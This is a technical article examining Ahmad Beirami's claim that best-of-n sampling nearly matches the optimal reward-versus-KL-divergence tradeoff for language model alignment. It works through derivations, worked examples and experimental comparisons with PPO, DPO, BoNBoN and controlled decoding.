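# Ahmad Beirami on best-of-n as the reference point for alignment methods

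## What does Beirami claim about best-of-n?

Ahmad Beirami is a machine-learning researcher who worked on language models at Google Research and Google DeepMind until June 2025. Much of his work there concerned alignment in the engineering sense, which means making a language model's answers score better on some quality, such as safety or factual accuracy, while preserving its other abilities. Most alignment methods train the model further. Best-of-n, one of the crudest, leaves the model unchanged and instead asks it the same question n times, scores the answers, and keeps the top one. Beirami claims that this comes close to the best that any method can do.

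"Best" here means the most improvement for a given amount of change to the model, which is how Beirami ranks methods. Both quantities have exact definitions.

### From a prompt to a chosen answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and each run draws one answer at random according to those probabilities. Mathematically, the model is a probability distribution over answers. The distribution before alignment is the reference policy, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. An alignment method replaces it with a different distribution, the aligned policy $\pi$.

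To improve the answers, engineers also need a way to tell good ones from bad. They use a reward model, a learned function $r(x,y)$ that gives each answer a single score. This score approximates the true reward, which is the quality people wanted, but the two can differ.

Given a prompt, best-of-n has three steps:

1. Draw n answers independently from the reference policy.
2. Score each answer with the reward model.
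3. Return the answer with the highest score and throw the others away.

Best-of-n leaves the model's weights unchanged but changes the distribution of answers that reach the user. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) write this new distribution as $\pi^{(n)}$ in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. At n = 1 it is the reference policy, and increasing n raises the reward while moving the distribution further from that policy.

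In their smallest example, a model has only two possible answers, a good one and a bad one, each with probability one half. Best-of-n returns the bad answer only when all n draws are bad, which happens with probability $1/2^n$. Two draws raise the probability of returning the good answer from 50% to 75%, and four raise it to about 94%.

### Drift, win rate and the tradeoff curve

The standard measure of how far the aligned policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

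$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = E_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The divergence between the aligned policy and the reference policy is an average over the aligned policy's answers. Each answer contributes the natural logarithm of its probability under the aligned policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The divergence is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies are identical. In the two-answer example with n = 2, the good answer has become 1.5 times as probable and the bad one half as probable, so the divergence is $0.75 \log 1.5 + 0.25 \log 0.5$, or about 0.13 nats. For a real model, the divergence is also averaged over many prompts.

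A policy's divergence is large if it often gives answers the reference model would almost never have given, but small if it only stops giving some of the reference model's answers. For example, a policy that drops the worse half of those answers and keeps the rest in their old proportions has a divergence of only 0.69 nats.

Improvement can be the average reward itself, or the win rate. To get the win rate, draw one answer from the aligned policy and one from the reference policy for the same prompt, and check which the reward model scores higher. The win rate is the chance that the aligned answer wins, with a tie counting as half. A policy matched against itself scores 0.5. For the two-answer model the numbers work out like this:

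| n | Chance of the good answer | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.67 | 0.748 |
| no limit | 1 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives a tradeoff curve that starts steep and flattens out. The first 0.13 nats of drift raise the win rate by more than 12 points, while going from four draws to an unlimited number adds 0.23 nats and raises it by about three. Other alignment methods have their own parameter in place of n, and varying it traces out their curve. Comparing two methods means checking whose curve is higher at a given KL divergence, which is on the horizontal axis. If one curve is higher everywhere, it "dominates" the other.

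With only two possible answers, though, a single probability fixes the whole policy, so every method that favours the good answer falls on the same curve. Differences between methods can appear only when there are at least three answers. Beirami (2025) wrote on Bluesky on 20 August, "My alignment research is driven by thinking about a ternary language model", meaning a model with three possible outputs.

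### What the trained methods aim at

The main rival to best-of-n is KL-regularised reinforcement learning. It trains the model to maximise

$$E_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the expected reward, and the second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model, with $\beta$ setting the penalty per nat. A high $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference model, and a low one lets it drift further for more reward. This objective is standard well beyond Beirami and his collaborators. Lambert teaches the same step as reward minus a drift penalty in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture from a course on training language models.

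The problem has an exact solution, which Beirami described in a post of 27 May 2025 as the reference policy "exponentially tilted with the reward":

$$\pi^*_\beta(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The tilted policy gives each answer its old probability times the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. No other policy with the same KL divergence has a higher expected reward, so the tilted policy's curve is an upper limit for every method. This policy is hard to reach because the rescaling involves a sum over every answer the model could give, and training only approximates the result.

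A reward model for safety does not measure whether a language model can still translate Portuguese or fix a bug, and training hard on that reward can damage such abilities. Beirami and colleagues want a small divergence from the reference model because, they write, it implies that "the capabilities of the reference policy are largely preserved". They add that a compliance team could use a guaranteed limit on KL divergence to show that the model it serves is still close to a reference model already known to be safe.

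The idea that a small KL divergence means a model has kept its abilities is more a premise of the comparison than a finding. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities changed, not which abilities changed with them. A skill that few prompts require could get much worse while barely affecting the average.

### Three claims and their dates

Beirami claims that alignment methods should be compared at equal KL divergence, that best-of-n does very well in this comparison, and that it is close to the theoretical limit. These three claims need different kinds of support.

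Beirami (2024) states the rule of comparison most plainly in *Language Model Alignment*, the abstract of a talk at the University of Southern California on 16 February: "An alignment technique is preferred if its reward-KL tradeoff curve dominates other techniques." He did not invent the practice. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) state much the same rule in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, an April paper whose last author is Beirami. They call such curves common in empirical work, citing four papers from 2023. In the best-of-n paper, Beirami and colleagues call these curves "customary".

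It is less clear whether Beirami also demands that other researchers report these curves with best-of-n on the plot. He doesn't state this requirement in any of his 2024 talk abstracts, but it is a fair inference from his practice. He introduces best-of-n as the "simple baseline", then turns to more sophisticated methods, and judges them all by reward against KL divergence.

Beirami's praise for best-of-n's performance hardly varied over the year. In the USC abstract, he promised to explain its "remarkable performance", with tradeoffs "competitive or even better" than those of state-of-the-art methods. The announcements for his 2024 talks titled *Language Model Alignment*, at New York University on 6 November and at the University of Maryland, use the same wording but leave out the sentence about dominance. In the introduction to the best-of-n paper, Beirami and colleagues go further, writing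 that best-of-n "consistently" achieves compelling curves, which "even dominate those of KL-regularized reinforcement learning". They base this claim about experiments on three earlier papers, two of which share authors with this one.

Best-of-n can beat reinforcement learning training runs, but it can at most tie with the tilted policy, which solves the reinforcement learning problem exactly. Yang and colleagues point out that this optimal solution must, by definition, do at least as well as every other technique, whereas the training runs meant to find it often fall short.

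Beirami's strongest claim is that best-of-n is almost optimal. None of the three talk abstracts describes it as optimal or nearly so, but the papers do. In April 2024, Yang and colleagues proved that best-of-n and the optimal policy become equivalent as answers grow long, under simplifying assumptions that they concede "may not reflect complex real-world scenarios". Beirami and colleagues then wrote in the impact statement of the best-of-n paper, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, that best-of-n is "an effective (and almost optimal) test-time alignment method". "Test-time" means that the method acts when the model answers, not when it trains.

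In the same paper, Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with a procedure that keeps drawing answers until one passes a set score. Best-of-n's tradeoff between reward and drift is almost optimal and better than the other procedure's, but they conclude that the other procedure gets more reward from a given computing budget.

### Since leaving Google

Beirami announced his last day at Google DeepMind on 2 June 2025, after three years at the company and some weeks before the conference. Since then he has written more about AI agents than about tradeoff curves. On 10 August he credited KL-regularised reinforcement learning with having "fueled" research on how to refine models after their initial training, but added that "today we are optimizing workflows/agents." This reads as a change of subject, as he did not retract any of his earlier claims.

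A month later, on 10 September, he posted the conclusion slide from a talk on reinforcement learning and alignment that he had given more than a year before, with the comment "It still holds true today." The NYU talk was only ten months old by then, so the slide must come from an earlier one. The post's text doesn't mention which talk it was or best-of-n, so it is decent evidence that Beirami stood by his general outlook but says little about whether he stood by this claim. That autumn he also appeared on the podcast The Information Bottleneck, in the episode *RL with Ahmad Beirami* (2025). Its published description mentions reinforcement learning, evaluation and the troubles of peer review, but not best-of-n.

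*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote for a conference that year, is a better guide to his later view. It attributes the near-optimality claim to "prior work" and immediately adds that best-of-n's performance "depends critically on the quality of the proxy-reward model". It does not dispute the earlier mathematics, which it describes as covering the ideal case where the reward model and the true reward agree.

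## Why is best-of-n close to the best possible tradeoff?

Checking that best-of-n is almost optimal requires comparing its tradeoff curve with the highest curve any policy could reach. Both curves have short formulas, which come from the same description of how a model samples an answer.

### The highest of n random numbers

For a single prompt, we can lay the reference policy's possible answers end to end on a line from 0 to 1, ordered left to right from lowest reward to highest, with each answer's length equal to its probability. A uniformly random point on this line then lands on each answer as often as the reference policy would produce it. Best-of-n picks n such points and returns the answer under the rightmost one.

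The rightmost point falls to the left of position t only if all n points do, which has probability $t^n$. Suppose answer $y$ occupies the stretch from $F^-(y|x)$ to $F(y|x)$. As Beirami and colleagues show, best-of-n returns it with probability

$$\pi^{(n)}(y|x) = F(y|x)^n - F^-(y|x)^n$$

Here $F$ is the chance that a reference answer scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-$ is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The derivation assumes that the model has finitely many possible answers, no two with the same reward. In the two-answer model, the bad answer occupies the left half of the line, so the formula gives it probability $1/2^n$, as before.

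### How far best-of-n really drifts

If every stretch is vanishingly short, the answers form a continuum, and best-of-n multiplies the probability of the answer at position $u$ by $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor under best-of-n:

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Researchers had used this expression as the KL divergence of best-of-n since at least 2020, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound.

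The formula overestimates KL divergence because each answer has a nonzero probability and so covers a stretch of values of $u$. The factor $n u^{n-1}$ rises across that stretch, but a model can only change the probability of the whole answer, which is multiplied by the factor's average over the stretch. This averaging never increases KL divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gave a second proof that also covers tied rewards and infinitely many answers, and showed that the formula is exact when rewards vary continuously.

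Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula's error is at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability that two independent draws from the model give the same answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the formula for n = 128 is off by at most 0.033 nats out of 3.86. Most answers of a few paragraphs are much less probable than that, so the formula is accurate enough for long text.

The formula overestimates the divergence when one answer is common. In the two-answer model, best-of-n can at most double the probability of the good answer, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.20 nats at n = 8, compared with a true value of 0.67. It gives 3.86 at n = 128 and grows without limit. Beirami and colleagues found the same problem in a real model, Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using the model's own log-probability as the reward. On prompts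 with little room for variety, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at about 20 draws.

This error made best-of-n look worse than it is. Published curves that use the formula plot each best-of-n point at a higher KL divergence than the policy actually has. Beirami and colleagues name four papers with such curves, one co-written by Beirami. The true curves are at least as good as the published ones, though the difference is negligible for long answers.

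They also propose an estimator to replace the formula. It uses only n and the reference policy's probability for the answer that best-of-n returned, and its estimate never exceeds the formula's value. In their numerical examples, the average estimate is close to the true divergence, but single estimates can vary a lot when a rare answer has a much higher reward than the rest.

### Odds of n to 1

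The win rate has a simple upper bound too. To match best-of-n against the reference policy, draw n + 1 answers from the reference policy, give n of them to best-of-n and leave one as its opponent. Each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the highest, so the opponent wins once in n + 1 times. Best-of-n therefore has a win rate of

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

if there are no ties. Repeated answers produce ties, which pull the win rate down. In the two-answer model, best-of-4 scores 0.72 instead of 0.80. Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n+1) is an upper bound for every model, and that the shortfall is at most $(n-1)/2$ times the probability that two draws coincide.

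For policies other than best-of-n, they use the calibrated reward, which is the midpoint of an answer's stretch on the line:

$$C(x,y) = \frac{F(y|x) + F^-(y|x)}{2}$$

This is the answer's percentile among the reference policy's answers. It is also the chance that $y$ beats a fresh draw from the reference policy, with ties counted as half. Averaging that chance over the answers a policy gives yields the policy's win rate:

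$$\text{win rate of } \pi = E_{y \sim \pi}\left[C(x,y)\right]$$

The win rate depends only on how the reward model ranks answers. Doubling every reward or taking its logarithm doesn't change the win rate, as long as the order stays the same. Best-of-n also depends only on the ranking, since it picks the highest-ranked answer.

### The curve nothing can beat

The tilted policy is optimal for whatever reward is in its exponent, so putting the calibrated reward there gives the highest possible win rate for a given KL divergence. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, worked out the result for a continuum of answers. The optimal policy multiplies the probability at position $u$ by a factor proportional to $e^{cu}$, where $c$ is $1/\beta$, and

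$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1}{1-e^{-c}} - \frac{1}{c}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = c \cdot \text{win rate} - \log\frac{e^c - 1}{c}$$

Choosing $c$ so that the KL divergence equals that of best-of-n gives a direct comparison. These figures are for a model whose individual answers are all very improbable, where the upper bounds for best-of-n are practically exact:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest possible win rate at that KL |
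|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.800 | 0.804 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.9412 | 0.9413 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 0.992 | 0.992 |

The gap is largest at n = 2, where it is 0.9 percentage points. By n = 16 it is about 0.01 percentage points.

The two curves are close because best-of-n is also a tilted policy, with a slightly different reward. Its factor $u^{n-1}$ equals $e^{(n-1)\log u}$, so it tilts by the logarithm of the percentile $u$, whereas the optimal policy tilts by $u$ itself. For large $n$, nearly all the probability is near $u = 1$, where $\log u$ is almost the same as $u - 1$. To match best-of-n's KL divergence, the optimal policy then needs a $c$ of about $n e^{1/n}$, which is barely more than $n + 1$. Its win rate is about $1 - 1/c$, which is barely above best-of-n's $n/(n+1)$.

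By comparison, redrawing until an answer passes a fixed score has a win rate of only 0.735 at the KL divergence of best-of-4.

Making n random can narrow the small gap that remains. At n = 2, 3 or 4, best-of-n needs about 0.02 nats more than the optimum to reach the same win rate. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) draw a number from a Poisson distribution, add one, and use the result as n. For evenly spread rewards, such as percentiles, this "best-of-Poisson" policy stays within 0.007 nats of the optimum at every setting.

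### Three answers, worked through

A continuum is the kindest case for these formulas. Beirami and colleagues also work through a model with three answers. From worst to best, their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their calibrated rewards are 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95. (The paper prints the probabilities as 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Those would give calibrated rewards of 0.15, 0.6 and 0.95, so the first two are evidently in the wrong order.)

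The stretches end at 0.6, 0.9 and 1. With n = 4, the chance of returning the worst answer is $0.6^4$, or 0.130. The middle answer gets $0.9^4 - 0.6^4$, or 0.527, and the best gets the remaining 0.344.

| | Worst | Middle | Best | KL (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.130 | 0.527 | 0.344 | 0.522 | 0.7605 |
| Optimum at the same KL | 0.142 | 0.482 | 0.376 | 0.522 | 0.7614 |

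The optimal policy returns both the best and the worst answer more often than best-of-n does, but its advantage over best-of-n is only about a tenth of a percentage point.

This would not be visible with the old formula, which puts best-of-4 at 0.64 nats. The optimum for this model has a win rate of about 0.786 there, so a graph using the old formula would show best-of-4 falling short of the optimum by 2.6 percentage points.

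### Winning often and scoring high

Everything so far concerns the win rate. On average reward, best-of-n can be far from optimal.

Suppose one answer in a thousand is worth 1,000 points, and the rest, all individually rare, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Best-of-4 returns a 1,000-point answer 0.4% of the time and averages about 5 points. At the same KL divergence, the policy tilted by the raw points returns one 15% of the time and averages about 155. But it only slightly favors the better ordinary answers over the worse ones, so its win rate is only 58%, compared with 80% for best-of-4.

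This extreme example shows why the choice of vertical axis matters. Best-of-n ignores the size of rewards, so it can't come close to the best average reward for every reward model. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, found that for a continuum of answers, best-of-n equals the policy tilted by raw reward if and only if the reward is a constant plus a positive multiple of the logarithm of the answer's percentile. There is no particular reason to expect a reward model's scores to follow that formula.

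### What the theorems cover

The theorem by Yang and colleagues concerns average reward, and it avoids the jackpot problem by making two assumptions. The first is that the model picks every token (a word or piece of a word) from the same distribution, regardless of what came before. The second is that the reward is a sum of fixed scores, one per token. A long answer's reward is then the sum of many small independent contributions, so no single answer can stand out the way the jackpot does.

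Let answers have length $m$, and let the number of draws grow exponentially with it, as $n = e^{m\delta}$ for a fixed $\delta$. Yang and colleagues prove that

$$\lim_{m \to \infty} \frac{1}{m} D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi^*\right) = 0$$

where $\pi^*$ is the tilted policy with a KL divergence of $m\delta$ from the reference policy. The average rewards per token also become equal.

This result has two limits in practice. First, only the divergence per token is shown to vanish, so the total divergence between the policies could keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than the answer's length. In their introduction, Yang and colleagues call the divergence itself "vanishingly small", which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. Second, the theorem requires an enormous number of draws. At $\delta$ = 0.1 nats per token, an answer of 100 tokens needs about 22,000 draws,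 and one of 200 tokens needs 485 million. The theorem doesn't cover using a fixed number of draws, such as 16, for answers of any length.

Yang and colleagues also ran numerical checks closer to that situation. With randomly generated models and rewards over more than 1,000 possible outputs, best-of-n stayed within 0.01 nats of the optimal policy for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, the divergence could be larger but stayed below 0.5 nats. These results are encouraging, but random rewards probably include few jackpots.

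In one lemma, they prove that if a policy stays within the KL limit and its average reward is within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, its divergence from the optimal policy is at most $\epsilon/\beta$. The proof doesn't assume independent tokens or additive rewards. The lemma applies to the three-answer model when the reward is the calibrated reward, and best-of-4 in that model is only 0.004 nats from the optimal policy.

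In October 2026, Balasundaram and Rameshwar removed the least realistic assumption by letting each token depend on a fixed number of preceding tokens. Their reward is a sum of scores for neighbouring contexts. They reach the same limit, again divided by length and with exponentially many draws. The theorem still doesn't cover rewards that depend on the answer as a whole, such as whether a proof is correct.

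Mroueh tried to replace the limit with a guarantee for finite n. For rewards between $-M$ and $M$ and a KL limit of $\Delta = \log n$, the result bounds the divergence between best-of-n and the tilted policy by

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}\, M \left(e^{2M/\lambda} - 1\right)}{\lambda}\, e^{-\Delta/2}$$

The last factor shrinks as n grows, but so does $\lambda$, the penalty per nat that produces a KL divergence of $\Delta$. As a result, $e^{2M/\lambda}$ can grow much faster than the last factor falls. The bound guarantees nothing useful even in the basic case of evenly spread rewards. At n = 4 it exceeds 300,000 nats, while the true divergence is about 0.4, and it gets worse as n grows.

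Mroueh's other main result is more informative, but it applies to every policy, not just best-of-n. If the reward under the reference policy has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, no policy can raise the average reward by more than $\sqrt{2\sigma^2 D_{\text{KL}}}$, where $\sigma^2$ measures the spread of the reward. The result doesn't show that best-of-n gets near this limit. Mroueh and Nitsure (2025) published a later version under the same title in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, with an abstract that includes the limit and the bounds on best-of-n's drift.

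The evidence is much stronger for win rate. Gui and colleagues assume that rewards are continuous and that no two answers have the same reward. They assume nothing about tokens, additive scores or the number of draws. Their theorems give both curves exactly, and their claim that the gap is under one percentage point comes from comparing the curves numerically. They argue that the continuity assumption is mild because any single response from a language model is so improbable.

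The bounds from Beirami and colleagues make that last step precise. Spreading each answer's probability evenly over its stretch turns any policy for a finite model into one on the continuum, with the same win rate and KL divergence, so a finite model's optimum can't exceed the continuum's. Best-of-n therefore trails the optimum by at most the gap in the first table above plus $(n-1)/2$ times the chance that two draws coincide. For n = 4 and a coincidence chance of one in a thousand, that is about 0.4 points plus 0.15. When answers repeat often, this bound is too loose to be useful. In the three-answer model it allows a gap of 69 points, but the actual gap is a tenth of a point.

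The best-of-n paper by Beirami and colleagues supports calling best-of-n "almost optimal" with two plotted examples, the three-answer model and a model with very improbable answers, and by citing Yang and Gui, but it does not prove near-optimality itself. It also leaves two conjectures open, one of which is that the proposed KL estimator is, on average, never below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of random numerical trials are consistent with this conjecture, but it has not been proved.

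The other conjecture is that no model gives best-of-n a better tradeoff curve than the continuum does. The three-answer model is consistent with this, because best-of-4 drifts 0.522 nats to reach a win rate of 0.7605, while the continuum curve reaches the same win rate at 0.470 nats. The near-optimality results would hold even if both conjectures were false, because neither is about the distance between best-of-n and the optimum.

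## What do experiments show, and what did Beirami build on them?

The theorems compare best-of-n with an ideal policy that training only approximates. It takes experiments to find out whether best-of-n also beats the models engineers actually train, and the main one dates from 2022.

### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how far one can optimise against a reward model before true quality falls. Human labels are expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its score as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of them. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies, using either best-of-n or PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement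 learning algorithm.

With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha' - \beta' \log d)$$

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the score from the gold reward model, which stood in for human judgment, rose and then fell as either best-of-n or reinforcement learning moved the policy further from the original model. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to decline past it. Gao and colleagues worked out their formula for the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then confirmed it with a run up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

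PPO was at a disadvantage here because most of its runs had no KL penalty, so its objective did not directly favour staying close to the reference policy. When Gao and colleagues added the penalty, PPO reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but not a measurably higher true reward. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

The contrast between PPO and best-of-n mostly disappears when true reward is plotted against proxy reward rather than against KL divergence. PPO starts with a somewhat larger gap between proxy and true reward but peaks at a higher true reward than best-of-n.

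Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence "should not be used to compare the amount of optimization" between algorithms. A policy can drift in directions unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a lot.

Beirami uses KL divergence slightly differently, as a measure of the damage that comes with an improvement. The warning still matters, because KL can be used to compare methods this way only if a nat does about the same damage under each. In this experiment, PPO had drifted much further than best-of-n at the same proxy reward, but true reward was similar, so most of the extra drift did no visible harm to true reward. It may have harmed other abilities, which Beirami wants to protect, but Gao and colleagues did not measure those.

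KL divergence works well as an axis within a single family of methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the PPO formula also fits methods that train on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

### Newer evidence

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the true reward. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts from a Qwen3 model and ran best-of-n on them for n up to 8,192. For the rival method, they computed the tilted policy without training, by reweighting the same answers.

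For both methods, the peak true reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. With noise-free labels, this formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fit the two methods almost equally well. This suggests that much of the gap in 2022 came from PPO rather than from the objective it was meant to solve, as the theory would predict. But the formula describes only the height of the peak, so it doesn't show that the two tradeoff curves coincide. And since Aouad and colleagues trained no policy, their results don't show how close today's reinforcement learning gets to the ideal.

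*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), a large industry benchmark, lists "Best-of-N" among the consistent top performers across more than 3,500 training runs with two-billion-parameter Gemma models. (The text counts sixteen algorithms in one place and seventeen in another, and the win-rate results cover eighteen.) Its version of best-of-n is a training method, so the benchmark is a less direct test than it may seem. The method draws 2, 4 or 8 answers, trains the model to imitate the best one, and then lets the trained model answer once.

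These are some of the win rates against the starting model, with a seven-billion-parameter model as judge:

| Training method | Summaries | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating best-of-n | 68% | 58% |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning with groups of answers) | 75% | 68% |
| DPO (training on pairs of answers) | 69% | 69% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

Imitation ranked inconsistently, coming fifth on summaries but tied for ninth on helpfulness and harmlessness. Each figure is based on 200 prompts, so it could be off by about seven points in either direction, and the judge is right only 70% of the time.

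The best settings were n = 4 for summaries and n = 2 for dialogue. Sampling that many answers and keeping the best would give win rates of about 80% and 67%, as measured by the reward model that picks the winner. The models trained to imitate this scored 64% and 52% with a two-billion-parameter judge, which is probably the reward model from training. If so, imitation lost a large part of the gain. The benchmark can't settle Beirami's claim, because Spangher and colleagues report no KL divergence.

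### Steering an answer before it is finished

Best-of-n has to write n complete answers before it can return one. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, a paper whose last author is Beirami, tried to get the same benefit by intervening earlier. Their method leaves the language model frozen and adds a prefix scorer, a second model that judges unfinished answers. The score of a prefix $y^t$, the first $t$ tokens of an answer, is the average reward the answer would get if the reference policy wrote the rest:

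$$V(x, y^t) = E_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[r(x, y^t z)\right]$$

The simpler way to learn this function is to draw complete answers from the reference policy and train the scorer to predict the final reward from every prefix. Those targets are noisy, since a poor opening sometimes gets a lucky ending. The variant that Mudgal and colleagues propose, CD-Q, uses the fact that a prefix's score must equal the average score one token later:

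$$V(x, y^t) = \sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z|x, y^t)\, V(x, y^t z)$$

At the end of the answer, the score is the reward. Training reduces the difference between the two sides of the equation. The example answers can come from any source.

Once trained, the scorer can steer the model token by token:

$$\pi(z|x, y^t) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(z|x, y^t)\, e^{\lambda V(x, y^t z)}$$

This again applies the tilted policy, but one token at a time, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the tilt. When $\lambda = 1$, scoring one point higher than another candidate multiplies a token's odds relative to that candidate by about 2.7.

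The blockwise version is closer to best-of-n. It draws K continuations of, say, 32 tokens, keeps the one with the highest prefix score, and repeats from there. The user can start reading after the first block. If a block is as long as the whole answer, the method becomes best-of-K.

Mudgal and colleagues compared the methods on PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, at KL divergences below 10 nats. When the reward was the length of the answer, blockwise CD-Q and best-of-K shared the best curve, ahead of PPO. For helpfulness and harmlessness, judged by a much larger model, best-of-K beat all the other methods, blockwise selection was far better than PPO, and steering token by token helped little. Best-of-K also came first on summaries, where the only other methods on the plot were blockwise CD-Q and IPO, a relative of DPO. These results are good evidence for Beirami's view of best-of-n, especially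 because the plots use the upper bound for its KL divergence.

### Does blockwise selection need a tenth of the samples?

Mudgal and colleagues report that blockwise selection reaches the same reward as best-of-K with "up to 10x smaller K". Their support is the length experiment, where blockwise selection with K = 6 matched best-of-50 in both length and KL divergence, so K was about eight times smaller.

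The saving comes from selection compounding across blocks. Their upper bound on the KL divergence is the best-of-K formula multiplied by the number of blocks. For K = 6, the bound is 0.96 nats per block, or 2.9 nats for three blocks, the same as for a single choice among 50 complete answers.

The result did not carry over to the learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness and for summaries, where blockwise selection failed to match best-of-K's curve. A weak scorer may explain this. On test pairs from the helpfulness and harmlessness data, CD-Q's scorer picked the preferred answer 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the full reward model. However, when Mudgal and colleagues attached the same scorer, without retraining it, to a larger model, PaLM 2-XS, blockwise selection performed on par with best-of-K.

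They also found that shorter blocks generally gave worse curves, so a faster first response comes with somewhat lower quality. Starting from a model already trained with DPO reduced the number of samples needed. At about 5 nats, K = 8 with the DPO model did as well as K = 32 with the original model.

A later comparison in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) looks more favourable to blockwise selection. With answers of 256 tokens and blocks of 16, blockwise methods that chose among K = 4 continuations per block got a higher worst-case reward than best-of-16. But the comparison doesn't account for drift from the reference model. Mudgal and colleagues' bound allows a KL divergence of up to 10.2 nats for choosing among four continuations 16 times, compared with 1.8 for best-of-16. It is fair to conclude that blockwise selection needs fewer samples for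 a given reward. The claim that it does so at equal KL divergence, which is Beirami's own test, is well supported only when the reward is answer length.

### Training best-of-n into the model

Other researchers have tried to run best-of-n only during training, so that a single draw suffices afterwards. The obvious approach, used in the industry benchmark, is to fine-tune the model on the winning answers. When Gui and colleagues tried this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the improvement was marginal.

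Their own method, BoNBoN, also uses the losers. It draws eight answers per prompt and keeps the best and the worst. One part of the training objective raises the probability of the best answer. The other part pushes the log-odds of the best answer over the worst up by a fixed amount, which is the average shift that best-of-n itself would produce:

$$(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k}$$

For n = 8 this is about 18. Neither part works well alone. The log-odds can rise even if both answers become less probable, as long as the worst answer's probability falls faster. The model then tends to shift towards very long answers.

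On a dialogue task, BoNBoN reached a win rate of around 85%, close to the theoretical 89% for best-of-8. DPO and IPO could match its win rate only with much more drift from the original model, in some cases with answers nearly twice as long. The estimated KL divergence did not capture these changes in length well, which is a problem for anyone who uses it to check that a model has otherwise stayed the same.

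Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, instead train the model to minimise its KL divergence from the best-of-n distribution. A lower bound on their objective has a familiar form:

$$(n-1)\, E_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log F^-(y|x)\right] - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $F^-$ is the answer's percentile, so this is KL-regularised reinforcement learning with the logarithm of the percentile as its reward. The number n is now a setting, so raising it from 10 to 100 requires no extra samples. Amini and colleagues first estimate the percentiles from about 200 reference answers per prompt, then train with PPO.

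Amini and colleagues tested their method on film reviews written by GPT-2, with positive sentiment as the reward. Among the trained models, theirs accounted for half the points on the frontier of win rate against KL divergence, DPO for 42%, and BoNBoN and ordinary PPO for 4% each. Best-of-n did better still, though they calculated its win rates from the formula n/(n+1) instead of measuring them.

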